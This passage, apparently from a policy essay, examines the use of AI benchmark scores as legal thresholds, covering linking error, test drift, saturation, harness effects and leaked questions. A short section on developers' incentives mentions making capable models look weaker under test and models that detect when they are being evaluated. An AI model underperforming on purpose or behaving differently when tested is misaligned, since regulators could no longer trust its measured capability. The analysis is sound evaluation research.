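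A 10% error in the slope matters most when the legal line is far from the linking models' average, as a frontier line usually will be. Suppose those models average 500 points on a scale like CAISI's and the line is at 775. The error would then move the line by 27.5 points. By Costa's figures, CAISI's 35 models would be enough to detect such an error if nearly all of them took both versions.

### Fitting a scale to a few uneven models

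Even when the test stays the same, a scale based on only a few models may be poor. Jiang and colleagues checked this by simulation, where the true abilities are known. They took realistic items and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated artificial answers with three versions of item response theory, and tried to recover the true abilities with four estimation methods. They repeated this under 18,000 sets of conditions.

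Older estimation methods could become impractical on benchmarks with very many items. Methods that could handle them sometimes ranked models and estimated item properties unreliably when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve. AI leaderboards often have both problems, with many similar small models and a few leaders. An unreliable ranking is worse for a legal line than a wide margin of error because the rule could cover the weaker of two models and leave out the stronger.

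CAISI's method is less exposed to this danger than most because it estimates only one number for each task. The risk grows when models have taken different tests, as in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In an edition with results for 147 models, GPT-5 scored 150.00 at its medium reasoning setting and 149.63 at its high setting, although the high setting did better on both of the mathematics benchmarks listed beside the scores. The two settings probably had results on different sets of other benchmarks. A legal line at 149.8 would cover GPT-5 at its medium setting but not at its high setting.

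The bell curve is a doubtful assumption for people too. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 sets of test and questionnaire data twice, once with a bell curve and once with a shape estimated from the answers. In more than half of the sets, the two curves differed by at least 10 percentage points in the share of people below some level of the ability or other trait measured. Every set had at least 500 people, far more than the number of models in CAISI's data. Lee also found that item estimates and individual scores could change while the usual reliability figures stayed almost the same, so a regulator could not use a good reliability figure to rule out the problem.

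### Two models near the line

For example, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46. The margins are 95% intervals, so the standard errors are about 14 and 23 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the models is 51 ± 54. DeepSeek's model is probably more capable, but the interval just includes zero, so the two could be equal.

CAISI has not set a legal line, but if there were one at 775, the rule would cover DeepSeek's model and leave out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The chance that a model truly lies above that line is about 96% for DeepSeek's model and about 13% for GPT-5.4 mini.

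These percentages assume that the errors follow a bell curve, that the line itself is exact, and that every level of ability was equally likely before the test. CAISI did not explain in its May assessment which sources of error the intervals include. Because it published them for a single edition of its scale, the calculation assumes they include no error from a later change of tests.

Now suppose the regulator has changed tests since it set the line, and the link has a standard error of 20 points. That figure is invented but modest, since a 20-point change would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 53%. The table shows how the chances change if each model keeps the same measured distance from the line and each further link adds an independent error of the same size.

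| Changes of test since the line was set | Chance DeepSeek V4 Pro is truly above | Chance GPT-5.4 mini is truly above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 13% |
| One | 85% | 20% |
| Four | 72% | 29% |
| Nine | 66% | 34% |

After one change, the chance that the rule wrongly covers DeepSeek's model rises from 4% to 15%. After nine changes, a decision that looks identical has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong for each model.

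The two mistakes are unlikely to happen together, because an error in the link shifts the line in the same direction for both models. If the correct line is 795, the chance that DeepSeek's model belongs above it falls to 64%, and GPT-5.4 mini's falls to about 2%. If the correct line is 755, the chances are more than 99% and 40%. A bad link therefore tends to produce mistakes in one direction. With thirty models near the line, the regulator might wrongly cover ten and wrongly exempt none, so it could not count on the errors averaging out.

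The margin of 54 on the 51-point difference assumes that the two scores are independent, and the true margin could be narrower. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks may have raised or lowered both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared error. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark results, describes a severe case. Leaving out an error term that two index levels shared made the standard error of the change between them 7.6 times too large at the median. In an early version of the index, the resulting intervals implied negative values.

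Ignoring a connection between errors can also make a result look too certain. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) recommends carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation instead of adding a separate allowance for the link at the end. The software draws many plausible sets of item characteristics, works out a new link for each set, and converts the scores each time. The spread of the converted scores includes the link's error and its connection with the other errors. A regulator could use the same draws to count how often each model scored above the line.

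### What an error means in months

An error in scale units is easier for most people to understand when it is converted into months of AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, so an error of 0.1 unit equals about two months of progress. They found faster progress after April 2024, and at that pace the same error is closer to seven weeks.

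The scale also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. On the fitted formula, a model that is 0.1 unit more capable can handle tasks about 45% longer, though this conversion is approximate.

A linking error of 0.1 units, equal to two months of progress, can change which models a rule covers because many models have similar capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of one another. They published the capabilities of 17 well-known models, seven of which would exceed a line at 2.25. A line set 0.1 too high would cover only four, dropping o3-mini, o1 and Claude Opus 4. If the line were 0.1 too low, it would cover nine, adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini. An error of this size could therefore decide the status of five of the 17 models, depending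 on its direction.

A moving reference avoids old links when every model takes the current test, but close competition at the top creates a different error because the leading score is partly luck. If ten models were equally capable and each score had an independent standard error of 0.1 unit, the highest score would on average be about 0.15 units above the models' true ability. A rule that set its line a fixed distance below the top score would then set it too high by more than three months of progress. The regulator could reduce this bias by using the average score of the leading group instead.

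When progress is fast, an error of a given number of points represents less time. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. At that pace, an error of 20 points equals about ten days of progress. Fast progress therefore makes the error less important for a rule with a tolerance in months, but it makes little difference for a rule with a fixed line, because a developer whose model is 10 points above the line still has to comply or show that the line is wrong.

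### Why an old model's score can change

Capability scales can also move without a formal change of tests, when researchers add new results and fit the scale again.

Alder's 62% gave it an estimated capability of about 2.24 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, assuming its benchmark had a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Suppose results from fifty new models show that the benchmark's difficulty is really 1.9. Alder's score is still 62%, but its estimated capability falls to 2.14 because the benchmark is easier than assumed. Estimates for other models tested mainly on this benchmark also fall, while estimates for models tested mostly on other benchmarks barely change.

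If the law had set the line at 2.24, Alder would now be below the line meant to represent it. If the law had instead defined the line as Alder's score, the line would fall to 2.14. A rival at 2.20, measured mostly on other benchmarks, would then become a covered model because of new information about a test it might never have been given.

The choice of fixed points, which set a scale's zero and unit, also matters. In the edition of Epoch AI's index described above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores exactly 130.00 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores exactly 150.00, which suggests that Epoch AI uses those two models to fix the scale. Scores fixed this way can't change when the scale is refitted, so any correction to them shifts other models' scores instead. If new results showed that the true gap between the two models was 5% wider, their scores would stay at 130 and 150, but a model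 halfway between them could drop from 140 to about 139.5.

A regulator can measure these movements by scoring the same old models under both the original and the new fit. *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) describes a similar approach that the OECD took for the 2018 survey. The OECD rescaled countries' earlier averages, compared them with the published ones, and used the spread of the differences to estimate the link error. For AI, models scored under both fits would take the place of countries.

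When the OECD changed its scaling methods in 2015, it left earlier results unchanged and included the extra uncertainty in the link error for comparisons over time. A regulator that did the same would spare developers from having old scores revised, but it would have to accept a wider margin of error whenever it compared a new model with an old one.

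## Does the score keep its meaning when tests change or saturate?

A margin of error covers mistakes in converting a score from one test to the next, but not construct drift, in which a series of tests gradually comes to measure something different from what the first test measured. Drift can happen even if every conversion is precise.

Suppose a regulator replaces its test once a year, and each new edition correlates at 0.95 with the one before. If whatever is new in each edition is unrelated to the earlier ones, the correlations multiply. After three changes, the latest test correlates with the original at about 0.86, just under the 0.866 that Neil Dorans wants before testers publish an alignment. After nine changes, the correlation is 0.63, even though each edition met Dorans's threshold when compared with the one before.

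AI tests have moved from recalling facts to reasoning, and then to long tasks in which a model has to act.

### From remembering to acting

MMLU, the general-knowledge test from 2020, gives four possible answers to each question, and many questions can be answered by recalling a fact. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten answers, drops many of the easiest questions and adds problems that take several steps to solve. Writing out reasoning before answering helps models much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

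The extra answers do little harm to a link. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 70% with four options and 64% with ten, with the same knowledge. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that test designers often change a question's difficulty this way without changing the thinking it requires. A designer can also put ten easy sums into one question and count it as correct only if every sum is right. Linking can mostly correct for this kind of added difficulty because it affects all models in roughly the same way.

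Extra reasoning affects some models more than others. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 existing benchmark questions on 18 scales of what each question requires, and used them to test 15 models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantitative problems. Switching from MMLU to MMLU-Pro should therefore favour small reasoning models over large ones that mainly know a lot. Costa estimated the slopes for this link from six models common to both tests, but even a perfectly estimated slope would misplace models of both kinds.

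Jo and Wilson (2026) observe in *Position* that a single MMLU-Pro question can draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. MMLU-Pro therefore does not test reasoning alone either.

The ARC-AGI puzzles changed more sharply but kept their name. In the 2019 and 2025 versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since the series began and lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities it requires.

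The scoring changed too. The older versions count solved puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the games, describes a score that divides a fairly efficient human player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%.

Results published by ARC Prize suggest how little the old puzzles reveal about success at the games:

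| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tie on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator who had set a threshold of 82% on ARC-AGI-2 would have no sensible equivalent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gap may come from differences in how ARC Prize ran the tests, which its results table does not list.

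### Is there one general capability to track?

Drift would matter much less if all these tests measured one underlying ability, because any test could then replace another. Two findings support the idea that they do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues also predicted most scores well from a single number for each model.

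Part of this agreement between benchmarks comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Data spanning several years therefore make benchmarks look more alike than they are. A legal threshold has to separate models of similar strength, often from the same year, and the correlations among those models are probably lower.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The main component, to which all the benchmarks contribute in the same direction, accounts for about half the variation in scores. The next component is the mix of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that Ho and colleagues cite. It is far smaller and only borderline significant. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were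 all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. Models may have one deep ability, so that improving it raises scores everywhere. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them together because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same scores today, but the difference matters for a law that has to last. If the abilities are separate, a developer could spend its money on coding agents and let mathematics lag. A link based on older, more balanced models would then misplace that developer's new ones. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, which seems about right given how weak the pattern's component is.

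In 2026, other researchers rebuilt Epoch AI's index with four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The new version predicted left-out scores clearly better than a single ability did, but it was harder to estimate. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed some older models differently on agent tasks. The researchers also could not reliably place current models on the older question-and-answer ability, because the tests that best define it had no results for any model released after mid-2024.

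With several abilities, the weights can decide which models the law covers. Take two invented models, Hazel and Rowan, and compare them with Alder, the reference model:

| Model | Agent tasks | Mathematics | Overall, with mathematics at 60% | Overall, with agent tasks at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Hazel | 80 | 52 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| Rowan | 54 | 78 | 68.4 | 63.6 |

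A rule that covers every model at least as good as Alder will cover Rowan but not Hazel if mathematics carries 60% of the weight, and Hazel but not Rowan if agent tasks carry 60%. This happens even if every score is exact, so more testing would not resolve it. Shifting only 20 percentage points of weight is enough to reverse the result. Abstract reasoning had that much weight in CAISI's overall score in May 2026 and had lost it by July.

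Scoring methods also differ in what they count as capability, even when the questions stay the same. Jo and Wilson explain that an average treats every question as equally informative, whereas item response theory can produce different ability estimates for two models with the same average, as it did on WinoGrande. They compared the methods on seven open models and eight kinds of task. The rankings were mostly consistent, but one model with the same accuracy on two tasks received a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions.

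Jo and Wilson also describe methods in which a question requires several skills at once, and strength in one skill cannot make up for the lack of another. These methods may suit some dangers better. For example, an average might give half marks to a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but never turns one into a working attack, which would overstate its ability to carry out attacks. A statute that only requires "similar performance" leaves the choice of method to whoever runs the tests.

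Even on a capability scale, a tolerance set in points may not always cover the same gap in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on Epoch AI's index come from modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. A fixed threshold is less exposed to this problem because the scale only has to place models on the correct side of it.

### What a ceiling hides

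Regulators and researchers change tests partly because models become too capable for them. On an IRT curve with a slope of 1, half a unit of extra ability raises an expected score from 50% to 62%, but raises a score of 98% to only 98.8%. On a benchmark of 400 items, the standard error at 98% is about 0.7 points, so a regulator could hardly detect the improvement. At 100%, the basic formula gives no finite ability, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better. Software can still produce a number, but only by using extra assumptions or results from other tests.

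A test that is far too hard loses information in the same way. The useful anchor models are therefore those with middling scores on both the old and new tests, and ARC-AGI-3 had few of them. The best of the four leading models that the foundation tested for the March 2026 launch scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. ARC Prize's results include scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 for 19 models released from July to November. On ARC-AGI-3, ten of them scored below 11%, six scored above 96%, and three fell in between. For other AI tests, Costa estimated that detecting a 10% distortion in a link would take 23 to 31 common models.

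ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set of puzzles, does not distinguish between the top entries in ARC Prize's results. Ten entries tie at 98.5% on it, but the seven of them that also have ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 35% to 100% on that test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise could produce:

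saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means noise could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends on how much noise one assumes. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87% on 400 questions. Their formula gives a saturation index of 0.92, which they call very high, but counting all 400 questions would lower it to 0.17, which they call low. When they tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but more than half the benchmarks changed category.

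The index also does not check whether the leading scores are near the maximum. In March, the index for ARC-AGI-3 would have been close to 1 because all the leading models scored near zero. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from saturation, though they admit the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

The study found saturation in 55% of benchmarks more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, so hiding the questions plausibly does not stop models from getting good at them. The evidence for this is weak, though, because only four of the benchmarks were private.

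A fixed reference can hold up better than a moving one when a test saturates. If Alder scored 62% on a test, that test can still show whether a new model is above or below 62% long after the leading models reach 100%. The regulator does not have to replace the test just because it has saturated, and each replacement avoided means one fewer chance of error in linking scores between tests. Leaked questions may still force a replacement. A moving reference does need harder tests, because its threshold lies among the leading models, which a saturated test cannot tell apart.

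According to Epoch AI, benchmarks on which scores rise gradually with capability separate models over a wider range, while those on which scores rise steeply saturate quickly. Steep benchmarks are more precise near their midpoint, so a regulator with a fixed capability threshold might prefer one whose midpoint is near that threshold.

### The setup is part of the test

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. ARC Prize connects each model to the games through a harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, but with the adapter for OpenAI's models it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize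 figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. If a rule covered models within 20 points of the leader, and the leading score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, the same model's score on the standard harness would be too low for the rule to cover it.

The choice of harness can also change which model leads. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, about two points behind Astra.

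OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised the standard harness then in use in July for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move and cutting off the oldest part of a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

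Both positions are reasonable, since OpenAI's setup is closer to what its customers use and ARC Prize's treats every company alike. In September, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it would publish both kinds of result. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize let it do. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and its best run cost less.

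The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With similar settings from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, even though it was tested on the public games, which are easier than the games used for the 99.9% score. A better model must therefore explain much of the rise.

Harnesses built for a particular test can distort results even more. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. If a regulator let developers use any harness, the result would partly measure their engineers' skill at preparing for the test.

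Computing power has a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when models get far more tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. The researchers, who work at or with Britain's AI Security Institute, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, let the models submit answers repeatedly, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

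| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight points. The study also generously counted a question as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. Despite these limitations, the results matter for linking, because raising the budget by a factor of ten or more changes scores a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others,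 which changes the relationship between tests.

Newer models usually gained more from a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. If a 2029 model scored two points below Alder with 1 million tokens and ten points above it with 10 million, a regulator still using its 2027 budget would leave the new model out, although anyone willing to pay for more tokens would get better results from it than from Alder. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. That would expose the problem, but regulators would still have to choose which budget counts for a legal rule.

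### What anchors can and cannot detect

Supporters of a common scale can answer that testers rarely replace all their benchmarks at once. For example, CAISI kept six older benchmarks when it updated its suite. A regulator could also rerun a group of old models on every new edition.

Overlap reveals several kinds of drift. If one benchmark becomes easier relative to the others, its results stop fitting the curve. If a company's models pull ahead in coding but not in mathematics, they leave a pattern of errors like the one Ho and colleagues found for Claude. A regulator can also measure the effect of a new harness by running the same older models with both the old harness and the new one.

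Anchors cannot reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If every old benchmark becomes easier for new models because developers have trained heavily on that style of question, the scores look the same as they would if general ability had risen. Old benchmarks also cannot show how much weight a new ability should have. When a regulator adds week-long agent tasks, the old models may all score near zero on them, and the old tests contain nothing similar to compare them with.

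Slow replacement of test tasks is the hardest kind to detect. Each edition can share most of its tasks with the last, yet after several years none of the original tasks remain. A regulator could check for drift by giving current models the original test and comparing its rankings with those from the current test. But by then most of the leading models may have reached the original test's ceiling, in which case it can no longer rank them against each other.

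Reading the questions can reveal some of what the scores miss. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics rate each question's demands from written descriptions, without using any model's results. A regulator could rate every edition this way and see, for example, that a new edition tests logical reasoning more and factual knowledge less. Zhou and colleagues found that many current benchmarks lack questions across the full range of the ability they claim to measure, or require other abilities as well. The ratings can also be wrong, because the rubrics depend on a theory of which abilities matter and a language model applies them. But they would still let a regulator see a change in the mix of abilities tested before changing the threshold, and ask lawmakers whether the new mix is what they meant by comparable performance.

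## What do leaked test questions and developers' incentives do to the score?

Linking error and drift would occur even if nobody tried to influence a score. But developers care how their models score, and test questions spread across the internet, where developers collect much of their training data.

A leaked question raises the score of any model that has learned the answer. If the question is also an anchor, the leak makes it look easier than it was, which distorts the link for every model, including those that never saw the question. Anchors are especially exposed to leaks because testers reuse them from one edition to the next.

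### Ten anchors, two of them leaked

Suppose a regulator uses item response theory to link its 2027 and 2028 tests through ten anchor items. The models tested in the two years are equally able, and eight of the anchors are as hard as before. The other two have leaked, and many of the 2028 models have memorised the answers. A typical model's chance of solving each leaked item rises from 50% in 2027 to 88% in 2028, so each seems 2 units easier.

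average change in difficulty = (8 × 0 + 2 × −2) ÷ 10 = −0.4

The simplest linking method treats this fall as a sign that the 2028 models are more able, and adds 0.4 to every ability it estimates that year. Suppose the legal line is at 1, the ability of the reference model Alder, and a 2028 model called Willow has a true ability of 0.7. Willow's developer carefully kept test questions out of its training data. Because other companies' models memorised two questions, the regulator records Willow's ability as 1.1, and the rule covers it.

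On CAISI's scale, 0.4 units is about 73 points, more than the 51 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. The line can also move the other way if developers later filter the leaked questions out of their training data. The anchors will then seem to get harder, and the regulator will underrate the next year's models.

A regulator could use the median change, which is zero in this example, instead of the average, or drop any anchor that shifts much more than the others. Both remedies need many anchors, most of which have not leaked, because if all ten had leaked equally, none would stand out.

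*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* points out that testers need leak-free anchor questions to link two tests, but cannot rule out a leak until they have linked them. One solution is to assume that this year's candidates are about as able as last year's, which may be reasonable for exam applicants but not for AI models. The other is to look for local dependence, meaning that answers to certain questions agree more often than ability alone would explain. This check needs no earlier test as a baseline, but with AI models it would probably raise false alarms, because related models share blind spots and several tasks may come from the same software project.

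Jurich (2011), in *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating*, simulated how leaked questions distort scores. Two test forms, each taken by 3,000 people, had 100 questions each, including 20 anchors shared by both forms. Knowing a leaked question raised a cheater's chance of answering it correctly by 50 percentage points. When a tenth of the people knew five of the anchors, the average score on the new form was about 0.4 to 1.3 points too high, depending on the linking method. When half of them knew all 20, it was 15 to 19 points too high.

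Honest test takers' scores rose too, by 12 to 14 points in the worst case. In another version of the simulation, the anchor questions linked the forms but did not count towards anyone's score. Cheaters and honest test takers then gained equally, so the whole error came from the link. None of the five linking methods prevented this error, including the fixed-anchor method that Habba and colleagues adapted for AI benchmarks.

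A regulator can avoid some of this harm by linking through old models instead of old questions. A model with unchanged weights cannot have learned a question that leaked after its training, though it may have learned ones published earlier.

### How much has leaked?

The milder conditions in Jurich's simulation, with one cheater in ten, may be too optimistic for AI. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that, for some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since re-examined that benchmark too.

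CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified in its May 2026 scale, alongside PortBench, its own held-out coding test. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the held-out one. Leaks could explain some of that difference, but GPT-5.4 mini trailed GPT-5.5 by similar margins, 8 and 37 points. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

Results on individual items can also suggest that questions have leaked. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a form of item response theory to 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Many items on several benchmarks had unusually high guessing rates, meaning that even weak models tended to get them right. The paper treats this as a possible sign of contamination. High guessing rates don't prove contamination, because multiple-choice items are easier to guess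 and some questions give away their answers. The study also included only four weak models, so each item's guessing rate is based on very few answers, and it did not count how many items had leaked.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has more direct evidence. It tested four open base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the correct answers. The researchers then recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong.

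| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. A legal threshold of 77 would cover all four models by their original averages, but only Hy3 by the adjusted ones. The adjustment is too harsh on models that could solve the questions they have memorised, and too lenient on models that know an answer without reciting the whole question.

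ERNIE also recited 35% of GPQA's main set. CAISI uses GPQA-Diamond, which is drawn from that set. So do Hobbhahn and colleagues, whose worked example for the EU also includes HumanEval. Both proposed ways of measuring capability therefore include questions that at least one developer's model may have memorised.

The same paper looked for signs of leaked tests in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them. Kimi scored 83.8% on 89 familiar coding tasks but 68.0% on slightly altered versions of them. The altered tasks may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

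### Why developers want high scores

Developers advertise benchmark results when they launch a model, and customers use them to choose between models. A company can make its models look better by choosing which results to publish, even if no test questions have leaked. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that launch announcements often give little information about the prompts, tools and settings behind a score.

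*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 launch, 10 from Google and one from Reka, a small firm. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but they disclosed this and supported their argument with an experiment.

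In one test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the difference was luck, but a company allowed to choose between the results could keep the higher one. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

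Training on data that resembles a test can also raise the score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A rule with a threshold on that kind of test could therefore cover a model just because it was trained to match Arena users' preferences.

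### Why a legal line rewards low ones

A performance trigger creates the opposite incentive for a developer close to the threshold, since scoring just below it avoids the duties. The developer might release a model that really is weaker, which lawmakers may welcome. It might also make a capable model look weaker than it is. Developers are able to do this, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

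No law yet uses a benchmark score alone to decide which AI models it covers, so there is no record of which incentive is stronger. That probably varies by developer.

A large laboratory has most to lose from a low score on its best model, because customers pay for the leading product. It also has little to gain from keeping that model outside the rule, since it can afford to comply and a compute threshold often covers the model anyway. A low score may be more useful for its cheaper models, which sell on price and may lie much closer to the line. Under a moving reference, the leading model's score also helps to set the line, so a low score could bring weaker rivals under the rule.

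For a small firm, compliance can take a large share of revenue. If the firm sells a specialised product, its customers may not care about general benchmarks, so it has a strong incentive to score below the rule's threshold. A start-up looking for investors has conflicting incentives, because the high scores that impress them might also bring legal duties.

An open-weight developer wants high scores too, since they attract users. Once it releases the weights, anyone can download the model, test it and train it further, so others are likely to discover a misleadingly low score. The temptation to score low is therefore strongest before release, when the regulator depends on the developer for access to the model.

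A developer may try to satisfy both incentives by advertising high scores on tests it chose and presenting low ones to the regulator. The regulator can compare the two, but a gap would only justify further questions. DeepSeek's model appeared about six months closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose, even though DeepSeek had no legal threshold to avoid. A regulator would need to know how large such gaps usually are before treating one as suspicious.

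### Detecting and deterring manipulation

Held-out tests give the best protection against memorised answers if they stay secret. CAISI notes that some outside parties may have seen the "semi-private" puzzles it took from ARC-AGI-2. Testing a closed model through its developer's servers also sends the questions to the developer, so the regulator needs either rules on what the developer may keep or its own copy of the model to run.

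Keeping the test questions secret does not stop a developer from deliberately scoring low. Independent testing helps more, because the regulator chooses the version, the settings and the number of attempts. The regulator should record every result, because a developer that can discard results can raise or lower its score.

Unlikely answers are another clue. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, estimated the abilities of 18 models and the difficulty of each item, then compared every answer with what the estimates predicted:

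surprise = (result − predicted chance) ÷ √(predicted chance × (1 − predicted chance))

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The surprise is about 4.4 when a model with a 5% chance of solving an item gets it right, and about −4.4 when a model with a 95% chance gets it wrong.

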